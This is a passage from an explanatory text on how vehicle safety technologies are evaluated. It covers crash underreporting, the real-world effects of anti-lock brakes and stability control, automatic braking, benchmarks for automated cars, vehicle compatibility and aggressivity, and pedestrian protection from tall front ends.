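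Glassbrenner estimated that improvements in crash avoidance and crashworthiness after model year 2000 kept 700,000 vehicles out of crashes in 2008 and saved 2,000 lives. The improvements also reduced the number of people who crashed but were uninjured, because better avoidance removed more people from that group, by preventing their crashes, than better protection added to it.

### Crashes that nobody reports

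All of these figures depend on which crashes the police record. Suppose 1,000 crashes seriously injure 40 people, and the police record only 500 of the crashes, including every one with a serious injury. The true risk is 4 serious injuries per 100 crashes, but the risk calculated from police records is 8 per 100. Glassbrenner's crash rates are therefore too low, and the cars she studied protect people better across all crashes than her figures suggest.

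American states also set their own thresholds for reporting a crash. A state that requires a report for $500 of damage will record more crashes without injuries than one that sets the threshold at $1,000, so the same car will look more crashworthy in the first state.

Differences in crash reporting can also distort a comparison between old and new cars. For example, a group of old cars and a group of new cars might each have 100 crashes and 5 serious injuries over the same distance. The police record 80 of the new cars' crashes but only 50 of the old cars', because sensors in the new cars' bumpers make repairs more expensive. The new cars then seem to crash 60 per cent more often and to have a lower injury risk per crash (6 per cent against 10), although the two groups have the same true rates. The two errors cancel in injuries per kilometre, provided that the police record all the serious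 injuries.

One remedy is to use only crashes that are likely to be recorded, such as those in which a vehicle needed a tow. Another is to estimate from insurance claims, hospital records or surveys what share of each kind of crash the police miss, and give the recorded ones extra weight. If the police record a quarter of minor crashes, each recorded one counts as four. This weighting can distort comparisons if the share differs between vehicle models. Folksam's ratio avoids part of the underreporting problem because it leaves out collisions in which neither driver is hurt.

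Police reports can also be wrong. Evans thought that perhaps 10 per cent of the survivors recorded as belted hadn't been wearing a belt. This error makes belts look more effective than they are, because it counts unbelted survivors as belted. Reports also tend to contain less detail about people who weren't hurt. Glassbrenner filled in missing details from similar records, and did so five times to see how much the results varied.

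### Lives saved since 1960

Deaths are much less likely to go unrecorded than minor crashes. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) used data on deaths to estimate that safety technology in cars and light trucks saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. The yearly number rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012.

His model estimates lives saved by working backwards from the number of people who died. If a device cuts the risk of death by 20 per cent and 80 people died in vehicles that had it, about 100 would have died without it, so the device saved 20. The total therefore depends on NHTSA's estimates of how well each device works, and its six digits make it look more precise than it is.

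Over the same period, occupant deaths per mile fell by 81 per cent. The technologies explain only part of that. Without them, about 49,300 occupants would have died in 2012 (the 21,696 who did die plus the 27,621 whose lives were saved), and the rate per mile would still have been less than half the 1960 rate. Better roads, medical care and driving habits probably account for much of the rest. Kahane's figure also depends on habits, because a seat belt saves only people who wear it, and belt use had reached 86 per cent by 2012.

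Crash protection accounts for most of the 613,501 lives saved, with seat belts alone accounting for more than half of the total. Crash avoidance technologies, mainly better brakes, electronic stability control and reflective tape on heavy trailers, account for less than a tenth.

The exact division depends on which technology is credited first. Suppose 1,000 people would die without either belts or ESC, belts halve the risk of death in a crash, and ESC prevents a fifth of fatal crashes. With both, 400 people die and 600 survive. If belts are credited first, they save 500 people and ESC saves 100. If ESC is credited first, it saves 200 and belts save 400. Both divisions are correct because the same 100 people would have survived with either technology alone. In Kahane's count, though, protection leads by so much that changing the order probably wouldn't put avoidance ahead.

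This is compatible with the roughly equal split in Glassbrenner's figures. Kahane counted deaths over half a century, during which belt use went from rare to almost universal, and many older cars still lacked ESC at the end of that period. Glassbrenner's figures cover injuries of any severity and only eight model years, when most people already wore belts and carmakers were starting to fit ESC widely.

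## What anti-lock brakes, stability control, automatic braking and automated driving did on the road

Kahane left anti-lock brakes (ABS) out of his count of the lives that vehicle technology had saved, because NHTSA had found that they did not significantly change the number of fatal crashes. Few people had expected this, since ABS had done so well on the test track.

A driver who brakes as hard as possible in an emergency can lock the wheels. If the front wheels lock, the car slides straight ahead however the driver steers, and if the rear wheels lock, it may spin. An anti-lock braking system (ABS) detects when a wheel is about to lock, then releases and reapplies its brake many times a second, so the driver only has to keep pressing the pedal hard.

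### Anti-lock brakes on the track

Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 14 vehicles with four-wheel ABS, switching the system on for some stops and off for others. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) reports that no vehicle rotated in 494 straight-line panic stops with ABS on. With ABS off, vehicles rotated in 72 of 88 stops on a wet road sealant, and in 11 of those they turned by more than 45 degrees. They also often spun all the way around with ABS off when the surface was more slippery under one side than the other. ABS also let drivers steer through a curve or change lanes on a wet surface while braking as hard as they could.

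Anti-lock brakes typically shortened stopping distances by 5 per cent on dry concrete and 14 per cent on ordinary wet roads, but lengthened them by 28 per cent on gravel. Locked wheels push up a heap of gravel in front of them, which slows the car, and anti-lock brakes prevent the heap from forming.

Because of these results, Congress told NHTSA in 1991 to consider new brake standards for light vehicles, including ABS. By 1996, NHTSA had seen the first crash data and postponed the idea indefinitely.

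### Fewer crashes but about as many deaths

NHTSA's first evaluation of ABS in cars, published in 1994, compared the last two model years without ABS to the first two with it. A run-off-road crash here is one in which the car rolled over or hit a fixed object such as a tree.

| Cars in fatal crashes, 1989–93 | Run-off-road | Multi-vehicle, dry road | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ABS | 431 | 1,021 | 0.422 |
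| With ABS | 463 | 858 | 0.540 |

Multi-vehicle crashes on dry roads are used as the measure of exposure because ABS seemed to make little difference to them. Relative to these crashes, fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 28 per cent. Over the same years, fatal multi-vehicle crashes on wet roads fell by 24 per cent and fatal collisions with pedestrians, cyclists, trains and animals fell by 27 per cent, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. IIHS looked at crashes from 1993 to 1995 and also found a 28 per cent increase in fatal run-off-road crashes.

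Kahane and Dang repeated the analysis with crashes from 1995 to 2007. Their comparison group was mainly cars that were standing still, were hit from behind or were not at fault in a collision on a dry road. They also corrected for airbags, which many models gained at about the same time as ABS, to avoid attributing lives saved by airbags to ABS. The table gives their estimates for cars. A "culpable" crash is one in which the driver of the car being studied seems to have been at fault.

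| Effect of ABS | Fatal crashes, all roads | Fatal crashes, wet or icy roads | All crashes, all roads | All crashes, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1% fewer | 1% more | 6% fewer | 16% fewer |
| Run-off-road | 9% more | 34% more | 1% more | 13% more |
| Culpable, with another vehicle | 4% fewer | 12% fewer | 17% fewer | 37% fewer |
| With a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | 13% fewer | No change | 8% more | 8% more |

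The estimated overall effect of anti-lock brakes (ABS) on fatal crashes ranges from a 4 per cent reduction to a 2 per cent increase, at 90 per cent confidence. The 6 per cent reduction in all crashes is more certain, with a range of 4 to 8 per cent. For light trucks, including pickups, SUVs and vans, ABS was associated with 8 per cent fewer crashes overall but 1 per cent more fatal crashes.

Some of these estimates required a further step, because many models didn't go straight from having no ABS to having it on every car. In one comparison, 7 per cent of the older cars had ABS and 88 per cent of the newer ones did. The ratio of culpable multi-vehicle crashes to comparison crashes fell from 0.589 to 0.506, or by 14 per cent. If e is the effect on a car that actually gets ABS, then

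(1 − 0.88e) / (1 − 0.07e) = 0.506 / 0.589

which gives e ≈ 0.17, the 17 per cent in the table.

The pedestrian row is the least convincing. If ABS saves pedestrians by stopping cars sooner, most of the pedestrians it saves should be on wet roads, where it acts most often, but it had no effect on fatal crashes there. Non-fatal crashes in this row, most of which involve animals, increased.

Anti-lock brakes reduce all crashes by 6 per cent but fatal crashes by only 1 per cent, so the share of crashes that are fatal rises by about 5 per cent (0.99 ÷ 0.94 = 1.05), even though the brakes do not change how well the cabin protects its occupants.

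ABS still roughly pays for itself. Kahane and Dang put its cost at $382 per vehicle, or $6.5 billion a year for all new American cars and light trucks. They estimated the benefit at $6.0 billion to $7.6 billion, even on the cautious assumption that ABS prevents only minor injuries and property damage.

### The Munich taxi drivers

All the American studies compare cars that different people chose to buy. In Munich, researchers instead randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with and without ABS, so any difference in crashes should come from the brakes and how drivers responded to them. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes the study, which collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and data on driving behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

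The researchers were testing risk homeostasis theory, which holds that people accept a certain level of risk, and that if a device makes driving safer, they drive less carefully until the risk is back at that level. ABS doesn't change how much risk people accept, so the theory predicts that it won't reduce accidents in the long run. The researchers identified six ways in which drivers offset the benefit, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating what ABS could do in some conditions.

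Evans's *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* reports that taxis with and without ABS had different types of crashes but the same overall crash rate. It also reports that the crashes ABS seemed to cause were less severe than the ones it seemed to prevent, so the total harm probably fell. The equal crash rates fit the theory that drivers hold their risk constant, but only if they were keeping the number of crashes constant rather than the damage, which would be odd for someone worried about getting hurt.

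In Munich the number of crashes stayed the same but they became milder, whereas in the later American result crashes became rarer but the remaining ones were more often fatal. Part of the difference may be that city taxi drivers do much of their driving in traffic and at moderate speeds, where leaving the road is seldom deadly. For the same reason, the Munich study, although the best designed of those discussed here, provides little evidence about country roads, where an extra run-off-road crash is most likely to kill someone.

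### Why more cars left the road

Kahane and Dang admit that they have no convincing explanation for the increase in run-off-road crashes. There are several possible explanations, and the evidence against some is stronger than the evidence against others.

One explanation is that drivers with ABS took more risks. In an experiment by Smiley and Rochford that supports this, 80 people drove on a closed course, half of them with ABS. The 20 who had been told about the benefits of ABS and had practised hard braking with it drove faster than people with ordinary brakes. The 20 who had been told about ABS but hadn't practised with it did not drive significantly faster.

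Most owners never get that kind of practice, though. *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001) reports a national telephone survey in which 65 per cent of drivers with ABS had received no instruction on its benefits before they used the car. Among all the drivers surveyed, 18 per cent didn't know whether their car had ABS, so they probably weren't taking advantage of it. A few respondents said they would change their driving habits if they had ABS.

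Mazzae and colleagues also looked for adaptation on real roads. They put laser speed guns and video cameras on bridges over four Ohio highways with 65 mph limits, measured the speeds of cars as they drove away, and used license plates to identify those with ABS. The cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at every site, but the differences were not statistically significant on dry or wet roads.

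By the European Commission's rule of thumb, fatal crashes rise by about 4 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in average speed. A speed increase of about 2.2 per cent, or 1.4 mph at 65 mph, would therefore account for a 9 per cent rise in fatal run-off-road crashes, and a roadside study might miss a change that small. The 34 per cent rise on wet and icy roads would require an increase of about 5 mph, which would be much easier to detect. Higher speeds should also have caused more fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but those fell.

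The study by Mazzae and colleagues makes it unlikely that people with ABS simply drive faster everywhere, but its conclusion that drivers don't adapt to ABS in the real world is too strong. The researchers measured cars on divided highways in daylight, usually when no rain was falling, and ruled out rural two-lane roads because working beside them would have been dangerous. The study would not have detected a driver who takes bends a little faster because of ABS.

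Misuse is a better explanation for the early years. Drivers had learned to pump ordinary brakes on slippery roads, but pumping defeats ABS. The pedal may also vibrate and make a noise when ABS works, which alarmed some drivers into taking their foot off it. From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran a campaign telling drivers to "stomp, stay, and steer". When IIHS looked again at the models it had studied before, the versions with ABS had significantly more fatal run-off-road crashes from 1993 to 1995, but not from 1996 to 1998. The models and model years were the same in both periods, so the cars' design can't explain the change, but their drivers had had time to learn.

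Harless and Hoffer found that the early increase was almost entirely among people who had been drinking. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers with ABS were in 64 per cent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober drivers with ABS were in 11 per cent fewer. Harless and Hoffer suggest that drunk drivers may have been especially slow to learn how to use the new brakes. By 1996 to 1998, the excess had disappeared even among drinking drivers.

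Learning can't be the full explanation, because the increase didn't disappear. The later studies covered only two or three years of crashes each, so the increase was no longer significant partly because there were too few cases. With 13 years of data, the 9 per cent increase is statistically significant, and it is similar in older and newer cars. A British study by TRL found that accidents increased among women and older men who drove cars with ABS, even when they knew about the system. TRL suggests that younger men may have the advantage of physical strength.

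Drivers often didn't press the brake pedal hard enough. In another NHTSA experiment, drivers thought researchers were studying their normal driving until, after 15 minutes, a Styrofoam car suddenly moved into their path. On dry pavement, 69 per cent of them didn't press the pedal hard enough to activate ABS or, in cars without it, to lock the wheels. That would explain why ABS helps less than the track tests led people to expect, but not how it could do harm, because ABS doesn't affect braking unless it activates.

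The remaining explanation is that a driver who panics may brake hard and swing the wheel at the same time. Without ABS, the front wheels would lock and steering would have no effect, but ABS lets the car turn, so it may leave the road. NHTSA's surprise tests found that drivers did sometimes steer too much, but few of them left the road as a result, on dry or wet pavement.

Kahane and Dang suggest a less dramatic version, in which even moderate steering is enough to start a spin on a wet road. A tyre has a limited amount of grip to share between braking and cornering. As a rough approximation,

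(braking)² + (cornering)² ≤ (grip)²

with each measured as a multiple of gravity. Suppose a wet road allows 0.5 g in total. A car that isn't braking can follow a bend with a radius of about 100 metres at 80 km/h. If ABS is braking it at 0.45 g, only about 0.22 g is left for cornering, and the tightest bend it can follow at that speed has a radius of about 230 metres. A driver who has heard that ABS lets you steer while braking may well ask for more than that. ABS can't stop the resulting spin, because it only prevents wheels from locking.

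The details fit this account quite well. A car sliding sideways tends to hit a tree with its side, and fatal side impacts with fixed objects rose by 30 per cent on all roads and by 85 per cent on wet and icy ones. Another suggested cause, longer stopping distances on roadside gravel, should mainly produce harder frontal impacts. It is also unlikely that carmakers happened to fit ABS to models that were becoming sportier, because Kahane and Dang found the same increase in four separate groups of cars, including one made up of models that had dropped ABS as standard equipment.

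### Stability control

If spins are what ABS can't prevent, ESC should do much better. NHTSA's 2007 evaluation, which Kahane and Dang summarize, found that it did.

| Reduction in crashes when ESC was added to ABS | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All fatal crashes | 14% | 28% |
| Fatal run-off-road crashes | 36% | 70% |
| Fatal culpable crashes with another vehicle | 19% | 34% |
| All crashes | 8% | 10% |
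| All run-off-road crashes | 45% | 72% |

ABS multiplies the number of fatal run-off-road crashes by 1.09 and ESC multiplies it by 0.64, so cars with both systems have 0.70 times as many of these crashes as cars with neither, a 30 per cent reduction. Every car with ESC also has ABS, because ESC works through the same wheel sensors and brake controls.

ABS raises the share of crashes that are fatal, but ESC lowers it by about 7 per cent in cars and 20 per cent in light trucks. This is because ESC prevents a larger proportion of fatal crashes than of crashes in general.

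Early ESC cars weren't typical, which could bias these estimates. Mercedes-Benz first offered the system in 1997, Cadillac and BMW followed in 1998, and by 2000 it was standard mainly on luxury models, whose owners may be older, richer and more careful than most drivers. To account for this, NHTSA compared each model with earlier versions of the same model that had ABS but not ESC, and measured run-off-road crashes against crashes that ESC was unlikely to affect.

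When versions of the same model are compared, the cars with the new system are also newer, which can distort the result. Evans's study of ABS compared seven General Motors models from 1991, without ABS, with their 1992 versions, which had it. In Texas, the ratio of wet-road to dry-road crashes was 26 per cent lower for the ABS cars. But among other models, whose ABS equipment hadn't changed, the ratio was also about 10 per cent lower for 1992 cars than for 1991 cars. Newer cars have different crash rates, and the 1992 cars came onto the road gradually during the year, so they missed some of the winter. After Evans corrected for both, the reduction from ABS was 18 per cent in Texas and 10 per cent over five states.

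A bias of that size could create or hide the whole effect of ABS, but not that of ESC. Even if newness also accounted for 10 percentage points of the ESC result, ESC would still reduce fatal run-off-road crashes by about 29 per cent in cars and 67 per cent in light trucks.

It is less clear whether the same percentages hold for cheap small cars. NHTSA's data ran only to 2004, and Kahane and Dang call the estimates early. A young driver in a light hatchback may skid more often than the owner of a large Mercedes, which would give ESC more to prevent. Or the young driver may skid when going too fast for ESC to help.

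ESC and ABS both did well on the track, but ESC did much better on the road. The reason seems to be that ESC depends much less on the driver. ABS does nothing until the driver brakes, and then works properly only if they press hard and keep pressing, while ESC can act before the driver knows that anything is wrong. Risk-taking doesn't seem to explain the difference. Drivers could take more risks with either system, and if they relied on ESC to take bends faster, it wasn't enough to cancel the benefit.

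### Automatic braking and the car behind

Automatic emergency braking goes further in the same direction, because it can brake for a driver who does nothing. It can also add force when someone brakes too gently, which was the weakness that the Styrofoam car exposed. That is a reason to expect its track results to carry over to the road better than those of anti-lock brakes did.

The benefit of ABS also depends on the driver behind, who has less time to react when the car ahead stops sooner. Evans studied rear-end crashes on wet roads in five states, using side impacts to estimate exposure. Cars with ABS were 32 ± 8 per cent less likely to hit the vehicle ahead, but 30 ± 14 per cent more likely to be hit from behind. If a group of cars would have had 100 crashes of each kind without ABS, they would have 68 of the first and 130 of the second with it, and the total would fall only from 200 to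 198. Counting only the first kind would make it seem that ABS had prevented nearly a third of rear-end crashes.

AEB could have the same side effect, so an evaluation needs to count both kinds of crash. The effect should shrink as more following cars get AEB. It may be smaller from the start, since AEB brakes hard only when a crash is close, and a car that was going to hit the one in front would have stopped abruptly anyway.

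A count of crashes misses AEB's benefit in making severe crashes milder, but it can also make a system look better than it is. Evans cites Canadian insurance data in which cars with ABS had 9 per cent fewer claims, but the average claim was 10 per cent more severe. The two effects roughly cancel out (0.91 × 1.10 ≈ 1.00).

AEB also depends on light, particularly for pedestrians, because its camera has to detect them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a system prevents 30 per cent of pedestrian crashes in daylight and none in the dark, and that a quarter of the crashes but three-quarters of the deaths happen in the dark. The system would prevent 22.5 per cent of the crashes but only 7.5 per cent of the deaths. Any system that works best in the conditions that are already safest will prevent a smaller share of deaths than of crashes, and an average over all crashes will not show the difference.

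### Automated driving and the human benchmark

A fully automated car has no driver to misuse the system or become careless because of it. Pedestrians and drivers of other cars can still respond to it, and those drivers may, for instance, follow it too closely. Deciding what to compare the automated car with is a harder problem.

By Kahane's figures, one person died in an American car or light truck for every 122 million miles driven in 2012. If an automated fleet had exactly that death rate, the chance of its driving M million miles without a death would be about

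e^(−M/122)

which falls to 5 per cent at about 366 million miles. So a fleet would have to drive that far without a single death before we could be reasonably confident that it was safer than the 2012 average. If one person died, the distance would be longer. For a fleet that is only a little safer than people are, it would be many times longer.

Even then, the comparison might not be fair. The average includes drunk drivers, old cars and country roads at night. A fleet of new cars that operates in only a few cities avoids most of that, and should be compared with sober people driving new cars on the same streets. Kahane's figure also covers only people inside the vehicles. An automated taxi drives part of the time with nobody in it, which lowers its occupant deaths per mile without making it safer for pedestrians.

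Less serious crashes are more frequent, so evaluators can compare them much sooner, but even a large reduction in minor crashes doesn't establish a reduction in crashes with serious injuries. ABS reduced crashes overall by 6 per cent, with a small margin of error, but had no measurable effect on fatal ones. An automated system might likewise avoid most low-speed bumps in traffic and still fail in rare situations at high speed. Evaluators therefore have to report separate results for minor crashes, crashes with injuries and crashes with serious injuries.

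Both sides of the comparison also need to count the same things. If a fleet's operator records every contact, however slight, but the figures for human drivers come from police reports, the fleet will look worse than it is, especially for minor crashes.

Automated cars still need to be crashworthy, because other vehicles can hit them. Some American crash protection standards are written for cars with someone behind a steering wheel, most obviously No. 203, which covers impacts with the steering control. Removing the wheel removes that hazard, but the person in that seat still needs a belt and an airbag. The airbag has to be mounted somewhere else, and it has more open space to fill.

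### What the track predicted

The track tests of ABS correctly showed that cars would stop sooner and stay straight on wet roads. The largest benefit on real roads was a 37 per cent reduction in culpable collisions with other vehicles when the road was wet or icy. In that kind of emergency, an ordinary driver mostly has to do what the test driver did: brake hard and steer a little. But NHTSA's drivers were experts who knew to press firmly and steer gently, and none of the tests began with a car that was already sliding. The prediction failed where the outcome depended on a panicking driver both braking and steering well.

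Track tests can capture some driver behavior. NHTSA's surprise tests on members of the public showed that ABS reduced crashes on wet pavement, but also that many people braked too weakly to activate it. But a test that lasts less than an hour can't show what people do after a year of feeling safer, or how long they take to stop pumping the pedal. Researchers have to follow people on the road to learn that, preferably after assigning the cars at random, as they did in Munich.

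## Protection of people outside the car

If automatic braking doesn't stop a car in time, the front of the car can injure people outside it, by pushing into another car's cabin or by hitting a pedestrian's legs and then their head. A crash test into a wall doesn't measure this danger, because it involves no other car or pedestrian.

In safety engineering, a vehicle's aggressivity is the injury risk it imposes on people outside it. Compatibility is how well two colliding vehicles share the crash energy so that both protect their occupants. A car can protect its own occupants very well and still have high aggressivity and poor compatibility.

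### Mass, stiffness and height

When a 1,200 kg car and a 2,400 kg car collide head-on at 50 km/h each, the lighter car's change in velocity (delta-v) is twice the heavier car's, and changing the shape or strength of either front barely affects that ratio. But which car crumples depends on the stiffness of the fronts as well as on mass.

As a simplification, treat each front as a spring. The two fronts push on each other with the same force F, and a spring of stiffness k absorbs the energy

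E = F² / 2k

so the softer front absorbs more. The table assumes that the light car's front crushes by 60 cm when it hits a wall at 50 km/h.

| Crash | Energy the light car absorbs | Energy the heavy car absorbs | Crush of the light car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each car alone into a wall | 116 kJ | 231 kJ | 60 cm |
| Into each other, fronts equally stiff | 154 kJ | 154 kJ | 69 cm |
| Into each other, heavy car's front twice as stiff | 206 kJ | 103 kJ | 80 cm |

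If the light car's cabin begins 70 cm behind its bumper, the cabin stays intact against the wall and against the equally stiff car. The stiffer car pushes the cabin in by about 10 cm, although the delta-v is the same in both car-to-car collisions. The heavy car absorbs less energy in either of these collisions than in its own wall test.

A 2,400 kg car hits the test wall with twice as much energy as a 1,200 kg car at the same speed, so its front must be twice as stiff to stop it in the same 60 cm. An engineer who wants a heavy car to do well in the wall test therefore has a reason to build a front that crushes smaller cars, even if the manufacturer doesn't intend that result.

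Height matters because cars absorb much of the energy of a frontal crash in two beams that run forward from the cabin. If an SUV's beams sit higher than a car's, the two sets of beams can miss each other. The SUV then rides up and hits softer parts of the car, while the beams meant to protect the car's driver hardly bend. In a side impact, a high front can pass over the car's strong sill and hit the door next to someone's chest or head.

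These differences tend to occur together. *Trends in aggressivity and driver risk for cars, SUVs, and pickups* (Monfort and Nolan, 2019) points out that designers often give heavy vehicles other features that make them less compatible with light ones, such as a higher ride height. This makes it hard to tell how many road deaths each of the three differences causes. NHTSA's study of crashes up to 2006 found that weight mattered more than stiffness, but weight is also the hardest of the three to change, since a manufacturer can lower a beam without making the vehicle smaller.

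### Counting deaths in the other car

Researchers estimate a vehicle model's aggressivity by counting the deaths in the vehicles it collides with and dividing by a measure of how many collisions it could have had. The choice of measure can change the result, as in this invented example.

| | Pickup | Saloon |
|---|---|---|
| Registered vehicles | 1 million | 1 million |
| Two-vehicle crashes in a year | 8,000 | 12,000 |
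| Deaths in the other vehicles | 24 | 24 |
| Deaths per million registered vehicles | 24 | 24 |
| Deaths per 1,000 crashes | 3 | 2 |

The two vehicles cause the same number of deaths per registered vehicle, but the pickup's crashes are 50 per cent deadlier for people outside it. Only deaths per crash measure aggressivity as defined above, but many published figures use deaths per registered vehicle because police forces differ in which crashes they record.

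Another approach is to divide deaths in the vehicles a model collides with by deaths in the model itself. If 100 car drivers and 25 SUV drivers die in collisions between the two types, the ratio is 4. If better airbags then reduce the SUV drivers' deaths to 20, the ratio rises to 5, and the SUV looks more aggressive even though no more car drivers die than before. The ratio can't distinguish a vehicle that harms others from one that protects its own driver well.

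Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, avoided that problem by measuring how the risk in one vehicle changes with the weight of the other. They found that the risk of death is 40 to 50 per cent higher if the other vehicle is 1,000 pounds heavier. NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, which summarizes an earlier version of the work, describes the data as all 4.8 million collisions reported to the police in eight states. About 0.19 per cent of collisions were fatal. The estimated increase at that stage was 47 per cent, which would raise the risk to about 0.28 per cent, or roughly one more death per thousand collisions.

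People choose their cars, so such data may reflect differences between owners of heavy and light cars in age, caution or where they drive. Anderson and Auffhammer therefore hold constant the weight of the vehicle whose occupants are at risk. In effect, they compare two people in 3,000-pound cars, one of whom collides with another 3,000-pound car and the other with a 4,000-pound one. Drivers have little say in what hits them, so this is closer to an experiment than a comparison between owners is.

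It still isn't a real experiment. Heavy vehicles may be more common on fast country roads, for example, where any crash is more likely to kill. But the range of 40 to 50 per cent comes from three separate identification strategies, ways of isolating the effect of weight from whatever tends to accompany it. The same bias is unlikely to affect all three equally.

Evans's formula for head-on crashes, which he derived from different data, gives a similar answer. For the driver of a 3,000-pound car, replacing a 3,000-pound opponent with a 4,000-pound one multiplies the risk by

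(6,000 / 7,000) × (4,000 / 3,000)^1.79 ≈ 1.43

or a rise of 43 per cent. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Anderson and Auffhammer included crashes of every kind.

Anderson and Auffhammer's working paper *Pounds that Kill* (2011) also suggests that the risk is higher still if the striking vehicle is a light truck, a class that includes SUVs and pickups. Weight can't explain the extra risk, so it points to the height or stiffness of those vehicles.

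Anderson and Auffhammer treat the added risk as an external cost, one that falls on people other than the buyer. They value it at $136 billion a year, equivalent to a tax of $0.97 per gallon of petrol. If owners don't pay that cost, they will buy heavier vehicles than they would if they had to pay it. But a petrol tax would be a crude remedy today because it would not apply to heavy electric cars.

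### The 2003 agreement

By 2002 NHTSA was considering rules on compatibility. According to a chronology by Public Citizen, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers wrote to the agency on 13 February 2003 promising quick progress. Two weeks later, the Senate held a hearing on SUV safety. These events led to a voluntary agreement. The participating manufacturers, which included Ford, General Motors, BMW and Toyota, had until September 2009 to apply it to all their vehicles.

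Manufacturers could lower the front of an SUV or pickup so that its energy-absorbing structure lined up with a car's, or add a second structure below the bumper. They also agreed to improve head protection in side impacts, mainly with side airbags. These measures address the difference in height between the vehicles and the protection in the struck car, but not the difference in mass.

IIHS tested this early on by comparing SUVs and pickups that already met the guidelines with others that didn't, using models from 2000 to 2003 and crashes from 2001 to 2004. In head-on crashes with redesigned pickups, deaths of belted car drivers were 9 to 19 per cent lower, according to Work Truck, but unbelted drivers did about as badly as before. This makes sense because lining up the structures helps keep the car's cabin intact but does little for a driver who is thrown into the steering wheel.

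The Associated Press reported that car drivers' deaths in side impacts by SUVs fell by nearly 50 per cent. An effect that large calls for some caution, because manufacturers didn't choose at random which models to change first. The redesigned SUVs may also have been newer or lighter than the unchanged ones.

According to IIHS figures in Automotive Fleet, the rate of SUV involvement in the deaths of car and minivan occupants fell by nearly two-thirds between 2000–01 and 2008–09, to 16 per million. The rate for cars and minivans in the same weight category was 17. IIHS's *SUVs no longer pose outsize risk to car occupants* reports that by 2013–16, car occupants were only slightly more likely to die in collisions with recent SUVs than with recent cars, relative to the number of each on the road. Pickups still posed a greater risk.

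The agreement explains only part of the two-thirds improvement. IIHS also credits the stronger structures and side airbags in the cars that SUVs hit. The rates are per registered vehicle, so they would also fall if people drove less or crashed less often. The comparison with cars of the same weight in the same years is more convincing, because these other changes should have affected both groups. It suggests that the SUVs' extra danger came mostly from design, and that manufacturers could remove it without waiting for buyers to choose lighter vehicles.

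### A trolley in place of another car

Euro NCAP measures compatibility in the laboratory with an offset frontal test, in which the car and a 1,400 kg trolley collide, each travelling at 50 km/h. Dummies in the car show how well it protects its occupants, and the damage to the trolley shows how dangerous the car would be to people in another vehicle.

The trolley carries a block of aluminium honeycomb that gets stiffer with depth, a little like the front of a real car. After the crash, technicians scan the block to measure the shape of the dent. A broad, even dent means the car spread its load, so another car's front could have resisted it. If a few stiff parts have punched deep holes, they would probably have gone past another car's beams and towards its cabin. The car loses points for denting the block unevenly or for crushing it all the way through.

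Euro NCAP can also deduct points from a car for how hard it makes the trolley decelerate. Engineers use the trolley's motion to calculate the load on an imaginary belted occupant. By the momentum formula, a 1,200 kg car gives the trolley a delta-v of about 46 km/h and a 2,400 kg car about 63 km/h. The heavier car's own occupants have the easier crash, but its mass counts against it in the trolley assessment, a penalty that a wall test doesn't include.

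Engineers can improve the dent by adding a wide crossbeam or linking the main beams to a lower pair. The trolley's delta-v is much harder to reduce without making the car lighter. The test therefore gives manufacturers a stronger incentive to address stiffness and height than to address mass. It is also only a frontal test, so it doesn't directly measure the danger a high bonnet poses to someone in a car hit from the side.

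### Heads, hips and legs

To test pedestrian protection, laboratories usually fire models of separate body parts at a stationary car rather than crash the car into a whole dummy, because small differences in the dummy's stance can change where its head lands. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice Crashworthiness Pedestrian Protection* (2024) adopts four of these devices from Euro NCAP: an adult head, a child's head, an upper leg and a flexible lower leg. The heads hit the bonnet and windscreen area, the upper leg hits the front edge of the bonnet, and the lower leg hits the bumper. The heads and lower leg travel at 40 km/h.

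The severity of a head injury again depends on stopping distance. Suppose a head hits a bonnet at 40 km/h and decelerates evenly. If the metal can bend by 7 cm, the deceleration is about 90 g and the head injury criterion (HIC) about 970. If the engine lies 2 cm under the metal, the deceleration is about 315 g and the HIC about 6,300. A bonnet that looks harmless can therefore be deadly at one spot, so laboratories test many points on it. Some cars have a bonnet that pops up when sensors detect a pedestrian, which adds a few centimetres of space.

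A cyclist's head tends to hit the car further back than a pedestrian's, often on the windscreen or its frame. Euro NCAP has extended its head tests into that area. The frame is hard to soften because the car needs strong pillars to hold up the roof in a rollover, so protecting people outside the car can conflict with protecting those inside.

None of the four devices represents a chest. This omission matters for a tall pickup, though it mattered little for low saloons, which hit a pedestrian's legs and tipped the body onto the bonnet.

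### Tall bonnets

When the front edge of a bonnet is higher than a pedestrian's centre of gravity, it hits the torso directly and tends to throw the person forwards, where the vehicle may run them over. *The association between passenger-vehicle front-end profiles and pedestrian injury severity* (Hu, Monfort and Cicchino, 2024) examines how much this matters on the road, using 17,897 police-reported crashes in seven states, each between one vehicle and one pedestrian. The researchers measured the front ends from profile photographs of 2,958 combinations of make, series and model year.

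Pickups, SUVs and vans with bonnets higher than 40 inches were about 45 per cent more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than vehicles with a sloping front and a bonnet no higher than 30 inches, according to IIHS's *Vehicles with higher, more vertical front ends pose greater risk to pedestrians* (2023). KSL's *Tall trucks, SUVs are 45% deadlier to pedestrians, study shows* gives the results by front-end shape.

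| Front end | Added risk of death, compared with low and sloping |
|---|---|
| Over 40 inches, sloping | 45% |
| Over 40 inches, blunt | 43.6% |
| 30 to 40 inches, blunt | Nearly 26% |

When the bonnet is higher than 40 inches, the slope of the front makes hardly any difference. At medium heights, a manufacturer can reduce the danger by sloping the front, without lowering the bonnet.

The study covers only crashes that happened, so its result doesn't depend on how often tall vehicles hit people. Impact speed is a bigger worry because police rarely know it and the speed limit is a rough substitute. If tall vehicles tend to hit pedestrians at higher speeds, some of the 45 per cent is due to speed rather than height.

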